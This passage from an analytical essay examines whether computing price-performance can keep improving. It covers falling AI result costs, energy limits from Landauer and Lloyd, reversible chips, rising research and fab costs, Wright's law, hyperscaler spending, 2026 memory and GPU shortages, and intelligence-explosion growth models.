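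The evidence so far shows that chip designers are making better use of integrated circuits, but it doesn't yet show a sixth technology replacing them. The century-long trend has continued for large neural networks, and probably for other tasks that divide into many identical pieces, but it broke around 2005 for programs that run one step after another. Jurvetson's chart stays on trend by switching from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then to AI chips. That is legitimate for a chart of the most computing power available per dollar, but the latest machines on it can't run every program at roughly the plotted speed, as those from the 1990s could.

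### From the price of a calculation to the price of a result

People who use AI care about answers more than calculations. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how much it costs to reach a given score on three tests: graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they estimated how price changes over time at a fixed score:

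log(price) = b0 + b1 × logit(score) + b2 × t

Here t is time, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches out the ends of the scale, where further gains are hardest. The number b2 gives the yearly change in price. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Across all models, the cost fell about half as fast.

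The estimate for software repairs is uncertain because it rests on 21 data points. How fast prices fall also depends on the difficulty. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure, about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75 percent on a science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, so the example is unusually favourable.

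To separate software from hardware, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Providers compete to offer these models, so prices should stay close to the cost of the computing. After dividing out the improvement in hardware prices, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, a threefold fall is about half of a tenfold fall and about two thirds of a fivefold one. Cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins account for the rest.

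The threefold figure is what remains after accounting for hardware and competition, so it includes every other factor. One is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model is cheap to run, but somebody first had to pay for the large one. Benchmark scores also improve when developers tune models to the kind of question in the test, just as computer manufacturers once tuned software to speed tests.

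Although the same results became cheaper to get, the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose between three- and 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and wrote out longer chains of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the progress on the science questions with this extra spending.

Falling prices for results support Kurzweil's view that software multiplies the gains from hardware. They also mean that a stall in chip price-performance would slow AI but not stop it, since software's threefold annual gain is larger than the 49 percent from chips. But a record of less than two years can't show how long software will keep improving at that rate.

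### Why the growth has been so regular

The doublings may have stayed steady for so long because the industry planned them. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a roadmap that showed suppliers what performance chipmakers would need and by when. A company expected to lose customers if it fell behind the schedule, and if it got far ahead, the other equipment it needed might not exist yet. Mead went further than Moore and described the law as a matter of "human belief".

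There is good evidence that targets can change the rate of progress. The Technium quotes Moore saying that manufacturers moved from a new generation every three years to one every two years to get ahead of competitors. IBM improved the density of its hard disks by about 25 percent a year from 1956 to 1991, a pace that protected its profits. When smaller rivals began improving faster, IBM set a target of 60 percent a year, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100 percent a year.

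The Technium argues that belief in Moore's Law can't be the whole cause, because hard disks improved exponentially for almost a decade before Moore's paper, when nobody had a curve to follow. It adds that solar panels and batteries didn't halve in price every two years, though investors would have loved them to. The solar example is weaker now, since panels became about 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s. Still, that is one halving every three years, and investors' desire for a faster pace hadn't produced it earlier.

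The end of Dennard scaling is a better test. Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s even though the roadmap was still in force and every chipmaker wanted faster processors. Hennessy notes that the roadmap lasted 25 years and ended about ten years ago because it had become "too hard". Targets probably helped companies coordinate and invest in overcoming the next obstacle while solutions existed, but they couldn't remove physical limits.

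The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis also think self-fulfilment is too weak an explanation, and propose that growth has to happen at three levels. Chips must improve, complete computers must be able to use the better chips, and enough people must adopt the computers to pay for the next round. A chip consists of vast numbers of identical parts, so shrinking each side of a part to 0.71 of its length fits twice as many in the same area. Cars have no such part, so manufacturers cannot double fuel economy every two years in the same way.

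At the level of the whole computer, engineers find and improve whatever limits performance, such as slow memory. Adoption follows an S-curve, and companies move to a new product or technology as the market for the old one fills up. Denning and Lewis argue that growth has to be exponential at all three levels, because a level that lags behind slows the others. After 2005, for example, extra cores made computers faster only where programmers found work that could be split among them.

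This account explains why computing improved when cars didn't better than the idea of a self-fulfilling target does, but it doesn't explain why the doubling time should be two years rather than five. Denning and Lewis derive exponential growth by assuming, much as Kurzweil does, that each advance is proportional to what came before. Their adoption curve describes the number of users, not machine performance. They expect exponential growth to continue for decades through jumps to new technologies. Their three levels describe what such growth would require, but a suitable new technology still has to exist when the old one reaches its limits.

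## How far computing is from its physical limits

The laws of physics would allow any technology that replaces silicon chips to be enormously faster, but they set a much nearer limit on how much computing it can do per joule of energy. If computing per dollar keeps growing 49 percent a year, silicon circuits of the present kind will probably reach their energy limit in about 20 years, and any computer that erases information will reach its limit within about 45 years.

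### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release some heat whenever it erases a bit, a single 0 or 1. The minimum, called Landauer's limit, is

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (about 300 K) it comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Erasing a bit produces heat, for a reason the physicist Seth Lloyd explained in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* in 2000. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one, so the present always contains enough information to reconstruct the past. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before. The old value must therefore leave a trace elsewhere, in the random motion of nearby atoms, and more random motion means more heat.

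Ordinary logic loses information all the time. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

*RENESIS*, a 2026 paper on circuit design, puts the energy of switching a transistor at about a million times Landauer's limit. Engineers can't reach that limit, because heat would keep flipping a bit held in place by so little energy. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, an AI research institute, the engineer Erik DeBenedictis put the minimum for reliable operation at 40 to 100 kT. The industry's plans at the time ended at about 50,000 kT with wires of typical length.

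Cooling a computer lowers Landauer's limit but doesn't save energy overall. At 4.2 K, the limit is about a seventieth of its value at room temperature. Physicists in Jerusalem estimate, partly from simulations, that a superconducting memory bit could work at five times this lower limit, according to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules to move one joule of heat from 4.2 K to room temperature, which cancels the gain.

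### Computing without erasing

A computer that erases nothing can in principle go below Landauer's limit. Reversible computing uses gates whose outputs determine their inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate again restores the original values. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs.

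Intermediate results would soon fill such a machine's memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way to clear them without erasing information. The computer copies the final answer and then runs the program backwards, returning the rest of its memory to its starting state.

Computing without erasing anything takes extra work. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) considers a long calculation in which the computer can store only a few intermediate states. With room for eight, it can complete at most 128 steps without erasing anything. Bennett's method needs 2,187 moves to complete those 128 steps, because it repeatedly recomputes states that it has already removed.

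Reversible moves also waste some energy unless the computer runs infinitely slowly, so a little erasure can waste less energy than none. Suppose there is room for four states and an erasure wastes as much energy as eight reversible moves. Taking four steps and erasing after each one wastes as much energy as 36 reversible moves. The same four steps can be done with nine reversible moves and a single erasure, which together waste as much as 17 moves. If an erasure wastes less energy than a move, the most efficient method is to erase every state as soon as it is no longer needed.

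Engineers have tried to build reversible computers from adiabatic circuits, which change voltages gradually and return most of the energy to the power supply. Running such a circuit at half speed roughly halves the energy lost per operation, so the chip draws a quarter of the power. Two chips at half speed can then do the work of one at full speed with half the electricity, as Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, explained to FirstPrinciples.

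Slow reversible chips use less energy, but a buyer needs more of them to do the same work. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. At those prices, a buyer who used two chips instead of one to halve the electricity bill would spend an extra $30,000 to save $1,500. Slow reversible chips will make economic sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to electricity, or if reversible designs save energy without losing so much speed.

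Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. It used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, which is about half a doubling in energy efficiency. Vaire deliberately kept the chip's logic simple, and Earley told eeNews Europe that the second chip would aim for competitive speed and size as well.

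In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips, none of which reached a commercially useful scale. He blames energy losses in the inductors, the coils that store energy between operations. Superconducting inductors would lose less, but he calculates that a large AI chip would need hundreds of layers of them. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) proposes gates based on electron spin that could go below Landauer's limit at 4 K, but has not built one. Experiments have shown that reversible computing can recover energy, but it has not yet made computing cheaper.

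### Koomey's law and the limit of silicon

Koomey and his colleagues found that calculations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the period after 2000.

AI chips have improved faster than that. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that their efficiency doubles every two years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.1 joules on Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and 0.44 joules on its B200 in 2024. In its fitted trend, efficiency doubles every 1.9 years, or every 1.3 years if each chip is measured on the shortest numbers it can handle.

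Complete systems have improved more slowly. The efficiency of leading AI supercomputers rose 34 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so it doubled every 2.4 years. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) found that the most efficient supercomputers of any kind improved about 15-fold between 2013 and 2023, doubling roughly every 2.6 years.

To estimate where this will end for silicon, Ho and colleagues added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

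energy per operation = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

N is the number of transistors that switch, with one wire for each, and Q is the energy of one switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of each wire and V is the voltage. Values for each quantity were drawn at random thousands of times from a chosen range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for an operation on 4-bit numbers.

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. That is 207 times the efficiency of an H100, if energy rises with the square of the number of bits. It is about 130 times the efficiency of a B200, which leaves room for seven doublings. These would take 14 years at one doubling every two years.

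*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the limit much closer, at about 10^−13 joules per operation, which would leave the B200 room for only a fourfold improvement. But Ho and colleagues report that the arithmetic circuits of existing chips already use only about 1.5 × 10^−13 joules for a 16-bit operation. The paper's estimate therefore seems to describe current engineering more than a limit on silicon.

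The estimate by Ho and colleagues excludes reversible circuits and chips that represent bits with something other than electric charge, such as spin. *UMD Researchers Work to 'Spin' Up Better Computer…* (Long, 2026) describes a spin-based chip project that the US Department of Defense is funding with up to $5.7 million. Its researchers hope the chips could use 100 to 1,000 times less energy than current devices.

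### The most a kilogram of matter could compute

Even a perfectly reversible computer has a maximum speed. In quantum mechanics, a system needs a minimum time to change from one state to a clearly different one, and more energy makes that time shorter. Lloyd used this to derive

operations per second = 2E / (πħ)

where E is the energy available and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds. He imagined an "ultimate laptop" that converts its entire mass of one kilogram into energy for computing. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

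In October 2026, MIT Technology Review put the gap between current technology and the theoretical speed limit at roughly 35 orders of magnitude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, which is consistent with that figure.

Nobody knows how to build the ultimate laptop. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees. Even if just one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would release 4 × 10^26 watts of heat, about as much as the Sun gives off.

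Lloyd also considered ordinary matter with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram of it could perform about 10^40 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would release more than 100 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. To approach this speed, the computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible.

### How many doublings remain

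Energy has a price, so Landauer's limit also limits how much computing a dollar can buy. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules:

3.6 × 10^7 / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 bit erasures

By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Over four years of continuous use, or 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, that comes to about 1.8 × 10^20 bit-operations. If each one erased a single bit, the number of doublings left would be

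log2(1.2 × 10^28 / (1.8 × 10^20)) ≈ 26

The true number of remaining doublings is smaller, because one operation erases many bits. The middle of Ho and colleagues' range is 300 transistor switches for a 4-bit operation, or 75 per bit-operation. If each switch erases a bit, that removes six doublings. Reliable switching takes about 60 times the energy of Landauer's limit, which removes six more. Charging the wires removes another two, leaving 12.

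| Limit | Improvement left | Doublings | Years at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, including wires | 3,800-fold | 12 | 21 |
| Reliable switches, without wires | 15,000-fold | 14 | 24 |
| Landauer, 75 bits erased per bit-operation | 950,000-fold | 20 | 35 |
| Landauer, one bit erased per bit-operation | 70 million-fold | 26 | 45 |
| Lloyd, ordinary matter | 10^24-fold | 80 | 140 |
| Lloyd, ultimate laptop | 10^35-fold | 116 | 200 |

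*The last two rows compare the speed of a kilogram of matter with that of current chips, and leave out cost.*

The first four rows assume that chips eventually cost nothing, so electricity is the only expense. Cheaper chips alone can provide nearly three of the doublings, because a dollar of electricity already pays for about seven times as many bit-operations on a B200 as a dollar spent on chips does. The rest must come from better energy efficiency.

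The calculation also assumes that the price of electricity stays the same. If it fell by 90%, growth could continue for only about six years longer. A tenfold error anywhere else in the calculation would also change the result by only about six years.

Kurzweil's and Jurvetson's charts use the purchase price of computers and leave out electricity. Their lines could keep rising after computing reached an energy limit, because manufacturers could keep making chips cheaper even if the cost of running them stopped falling. The limit would stop the fall in the full cost of a calculation, which includes electricity and which Nordhaus measured.

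On these figures, silicon could keep improving at the present pace until about 2046, just past Kurzweil's date for the singularity. He estimates that price-performance could still improve "trillions fold", but that would require reversible computing or vastly cheaper energy. Modis's sevenfold limit has no basis in the physics of energy.

Engineers may not be able to get close to this limit, however. Ho and colleagues' central estimate allows for voltages as low as 0.1 volts and wires far shorter than manufacturers plan to make. The industry roadmap they cite projects about 0.6 volts and a gate pitch of 38 nanometres in 2037. With those values and 300 switches per operation, their formula gives an efficiency only about 11 times that of an H100, or three and a half doublings.

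Roadmaps can also be too pessimistic. In the early 2000s, the industry expected that by the end of the decade, leakage would account for most of the power processors used. Manufacturers then adopted a new transistor shape that leaked far less, and the forecast proved wrong.

Progress can stop long before it reaches a physical limit. Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter is about 10^15 operations per bit per second, but heat stopped clock speeds from rising when they were still nearly 300,000 times lower.

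## Whether the rising cost of progress can be paid

Engineers may know how to build a better chip that nobody can afford to develop. Chip research has become much less productive since the 1970s, and a leading factory now costs tens of billions of dollars. Growing sales have covered these costs so far. But more than half of the recent growth in total compute comes from increased spending, which can't keep rising at its current rate of about 70 percent a year for more than a few years.

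### More researchers for every doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep Moore's Law going. They added up the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers and divided it by the pay of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could hire, so higher salaries don't count as more effort. They then calculated

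research productivity = yearly growth in transistors per chip / number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip doubled steadily every two years. From the early 1970s to 2014, the number of researchers rose about 18-fold, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell to about an eighteenth of what it had been.

An 18-fold rise over 21 or 22 doublings means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last. If that pattern continued and the number of researchers stopped growing, the next doubling would take two years and the tenth nearly seven. The ten doublings would take 39 years in total, instead of 20 at a steady two years each. If research grew 3 percent a year, roughly as fast as the world economy, the doubling time would settle at about four and a half years. Unless something else, such as AI,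 takes over part of the work, the growing need for research therefore slows progress but doesn't stop it.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, calls steady exponential growth an odd standard. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so one more doubling added far more transistors than a doubling did then. By that measure, a researcher now adds over a million times as many transistors as one did then. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but Kurzweil's dates depend on doublings, which do need more people.

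Better chip designs have also raised computing per dollar without a matching rise in transistors, so the productivity of research into cheaper computing may have fallen less than the study estimates. But if transistor growth has slowed, as Koomey finds, research productivity as the study measures it has fallen further.

### The price of a chip factory

Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Around 2015, Samsung planned a memory factory in South Korea for about $14 billion. Ten years later, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, or less than $28 billion per factory. At the rate given by Rock's law, a factory would have cost nearly $80 billion by then. Factories differ in size and product, so the comparison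 is rough, but costs seem to have risen more slowly than the law implies.

A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors if it fits enough more of them on each wafer. Suppose a factory costs twice as much as one built four years earlier and processes the same number of silicon wafers. If density has doubled twice in that time, the building cost per transistor has halved. But if density doubles only every seven years, as imec's roadmap implies, and factory prices double every four, the building cost per transistor would rise by almost 8 percent a year.

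Higher costs have also reduced the number of competitors. About 25 companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do. Each can spread its costs over more customers, but buyers have fewer alternatives when supplies run short.

### Wright's law

The main counter-argument is that production itself lowers costs. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is usually written as

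cost = A × x^(−w)

where x is the number of units made so far, A is the cost of the first unit and w sets how fast the cost falls. With w at 0.32, every doubling of x lowers the cost by 20 percent. Workers and engineers learn as they produce, and larger sales also pay for research and bigger factories. If cheaper chips attract enough new buyers, the industry can finance its next improvement even though that improvement costs more than the last.

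In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law on 62 technologies, from beer to memory chips, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted six formulas to the early part of each record and checked how well each formula predicted the rest. One was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year however much is produced. Wright's law forecast best, with this version of Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on yearly production did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the scale of production.

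The two laws perform almost equally because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls at a continuous rate m and cumulative production grows at a rate g, then

cost = A × e^(−mt)

x = C × e^(gt)

where A and C are starting values. Solving the lower equation for t and substituting it into the upper one makes cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. While production keeps growing at the same rate, the two laws give the same forecast.

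Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law predict different costs once production stops growing. Suppose an industry has made 100 million chips and makes 50 million a year from then on. Its cumulative output doubles in two years, then after another four, then after another eight. Under Wright's law, each 20 percent fall in cost would therefore take twice as long as the one before, while under the generalised Moore's law the cost would keep falling at its old pace.

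*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) confirmed on 51 products that Moore's law and Wright's law forecast about equally well. It also showed that Wright's law can do clearly better only if production grows irregularly, which is rare. Even a good fit wouldn't prove that producing more lowers costs, because lower prices also increase sales.

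The Second World War provided a better test, because armies ordered weapons for military reasons, not because they had become cheaper. Production rose and fell with the war instead of following a smooth curve. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found that production experience and progress unrelated to it contributed about equally to lower costs. If the same is true of chips, a slowdown in sales would slow improvements in price-performance without stopping them.

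### How much of the growth is spending

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, so spending must account for

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 56 percent of the growth and better price-performance for about 44 percent. The two trends cover slightly different periods, but we can check this split directly by adding up Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures by year.

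| Period | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 compared with 2023 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 compared with 2024 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Fitted yearly trends | 1.7-fold | 1.49-fold | 2.5-fold |

Spending provided most of the growth in 2024, but price-performance was the larger factor in 2025 because of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars* finds a similar rise in spending in company accounts, where capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70 percent a year since early 2023.

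### When spending has to slow

Six of the largest cloud companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, as *Media Monitor* reports. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If spending kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would match that figure after

ln(120 / 0.7) / ln(1.7) ≈ 9.7 years

Assuming the world economy grows 3 percent a year delays the date by only about half a year. Changing the starting figure also makes little difference. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that nine cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026. Starting from that figure brings the date forward by about seven months.

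Spending growth must slow long before then, since people also need food and housing. On this path, spending would reach 4 percent of world output in 2030 and 7 percent in 2031. Britain spent about 7 percent of its national income on railways in 1847, at the height of a boom that soon collapsed.

The companies' income is a nearer limit. According to Epoch AI, capital spending will use up all the cash that the five companies' operations generate if it stays on trend. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's projection that the four largest will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses bring in. They can borrow the difference for a while if lenders expect AI revenue to catch up.

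Most forecasts include a slowdown. TrendForce expects spending to grow 60 percent in 2027, after 106 percent in 2026. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect spending of $1.1 trillion in 2027 and about the same each year through 2030. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Boom Drives Data Center Capex to $1.7 Trillion by 2030* (2026) implies growth of about 14 percent a year from 2026.

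Such forecasts have been far too low lately. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that analysts have raised their 2027 estimates for five companies by an average of 183 percent, compared with a usual revision of 33 percent. The slowdown may therefore come later than analysts expect, though the size of world output limits the delay to a few more years.

### What growth would remain

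If spending grew only as fast as the world economy and price-performance kept its pace, the computing power sold each year would still grow by

1.49 × 1.03 ≈ 1.53

or 53 percent a year. But if experience lowers costs, slower spending also slows price-performance. Under Wright's law, price-performance grows at w times the rate of cumulative production. If spending grows at a continuous rate s and price-performance at m, production grows at s + m, which gives

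m = w × (s + m)

m = s × w / (1 − w)

Recent rates for AI chips give a w of about 0.44, so cost falls 26 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. The table applies 3 percent growth in spending to three assumptions about what lowers the price. The middle row follows the wartime result and assumes that half of today's improvement comes with time and half with experience.

| What lowers the price | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold | Gain in yearly sales after ten years |
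|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 49% a year | 53% a year | 73-fold |
| Time and experience equally | 30% a year | 34% a year | 19-fold |
| Experience alone | 2% a year | 5% a year | 1.7-fold |

*These are the rates once cumulative production has adjusted to the slower growth in spending. At the present 2.5-fold pace, the ten-year gain would be about 9,500-fold.*

Under Wright's law, growing demand can pay for the rising cost of progress, but progress then depends on demand continuing to grow. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because w comes from only three years of data and price-performance improved for decades without a spending boom like today's. The middle row is the most plausible of the three. Price-performance would then double about every 2.6 years, which is slower than the long-run average on Jurvetson's chart but would still give a tenfold gain in under nine years.

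### The shortages of 2026

Demand for AI computing has already grown faster than suppliers can increase production. In April 2026, an analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) listed shortages of electricity, grid connections, memory and chip manufacturing capacity.

Memory prices have risen most. Nearly every computer uses DRAM as its working memory, and AI chips need large amounts of a stacked version. TrendForce forecast that contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 would rise 90 to 95 percent for ordinary DRAM and 80 to 85 percent for stacked memory, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026). By the third quarter, DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4 percent, as TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports, so buyers were paying about four and a half times as much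 for the same amount of memory. A gigabit cost $1.90, nearly double its price at the previous peak in 2018.

Renting an AI chip has also become more expensive. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents have risen since January by 160 percent for Nvidia's H200, 120 percent for its newer B200 and 35 percent for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143, 111 and 54 percent for the same chips, using the same data provider, and adds that rents for most of the chips fell in the first quarter before climbing. The increase also depends on which prices one counts. In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

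The shortages have therefore raised the price of rented computing. A 120 percent rise in the rent of a B200 cancels about two years of improvement at 49 percent a year. The effect on companies that buy chips is less clear, because Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices, according to Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026). Those higher prices add 15 percent to what the same purchases would otherwise have cost. If chips improved at their usual rate, a dollar would still buy about 30 percent more computing than a year earlier, but part of the growth in spending buys no additional computing.

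A shortage of electricity slows progress mainly by delaying the use of new chips. Electricity makes up only about an eighth of the combined cost of a modern AI chip and the power it uses, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by about 12 percent. But a chip that sits unused for a year waiting for a grid connection earns its owner nothing in that time and falls a year behind newer chips. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, and new power lines can take longer.

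### A pause or a change of trend

Whether prices return to their old path after a shock depends partly on how one models them. In the study of 62 technologies, prices scatter around a fixed line, so an unusually high price should soon come back down. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead used a random walk:

log price this year = log price last year + trend + random shock

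In the random walk model, a shock has a lasting effect because the price resumes falling at its usual rate from the new level. In tests on 53 technologies, its forecasts were more accurate on average, particularly over short periods.

For DRAM, Farmer and Lafond estimated a trend of −0.45 a year in the natural logarithm of price, with typical shocks of 0.38. A 4.5-fold rise adds 1.5 to the logarithm, which is about 2 above the trend, or five times a typical shock. In their model, a rise that large should not happen by chance. If the price started falling again at the old rate, it would take more than three years to return to its pre-shortage level.

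The cause of the rise gives some reason to expect a quicker recovery. Revenue has more than quadrupled while output has barely changed, so most of the extra revenue must be profit rather than higher production costs. High profits pay for new factories and give companies a reason to build them. Solar panel prices similarly rose for a while in the 2000s, when materials became scarce, then fell steeply in the 2010s.

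But the recovery has not begun. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that price increases slowed sharply in the fourth quarter, but that industry sources expect leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 percent less for another two to three quarters. According to TechRadar's report, supplies will remain tight into 2028.

A pause of several years in the decline of memory prices and chip rents is more likely than a permanent change in the trend. If memory still sells at several times its 2025 price after new factories have opened and manufacturers' profit margins have returned to normal, that would be evidence of a permanent change. Electricity is less likely to follow the same pattern. Farmer and Lafond note that, adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. A shortage of power could therefore limit total compute long after chips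 are plentiful again.

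## Whether computing speeds up its own improvement

Rising research costs would matter less if computers did the research, because each improvement in computing would then help produce the next. Good's intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's equations both rely on this feedback. The feedback accelerates growth only if computers get better at research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Otherwise growth slows, as Modis expects. In 2026 AI did much of the work of building new AI models, but it had little visible effect on the price of computing.

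### When feedback produces an explosion

Economists often describe research with an equation of this kind:

growth rate of A = c × R / A^b

Here A is the level of a technology, such as price-performance, R is research effort, c is a constant, and b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each time A doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 2^b times as much research. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply about 14 percent more research per doubling, so b is about 0.19.

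Better technology doesn't automatically increase R if people do all the research. But if computers do it, R rises along with A, and the outcome depends on how much research each doubling adds.

| Research available after each doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times as much | 4.2 years | 30 years | Slowing |
| 1.14 times as much | 2 years | 20 years | Exponential |
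| 1.25 times as much | 0.9 years | 14 years | Infinite after 23 years |
| Twice as much | 5 days | 4.6 years | Infinite soon afterwards |

*The first doubling takes two years, and each doubling raises the research needed by 14 percent.*

A fairly small change in what each doubling supplies turns a slowdown into runaway growth. So an explosion could happen even if ideas keep getting harder to find, and it may not happen even if computers do all the research. In the bottom row, research is fully automated, so a dollar that buys twice as much computing also buys twice as many machine researchers. The researchers in this scenario never wait for an experiment or a factory, which is why the tenth doubling takes an absurd five days.

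Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, so the industry already had a feedback loop, but it was too weak to sustain exponential growth by itself. Companies had to keep adding researchers to maintain the pace, even though the researchers' computers had improved enormously. The 14 percent is the extra effort people had to supply on top of that help. A machine that could replace an engineer would contribute far more than design software does, so this history doesn't show how strong the loop could become.

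### Thorstad's and Felten's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that believers in an intelligence explosion haven't justified the growth they assume. He criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, for a model in which the growth rate of intelligence equals "optimization power" (design effort) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort each additional unit of intelligence requires). In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

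Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove it. He also rejects Chalmers's example of Turing because it comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful.

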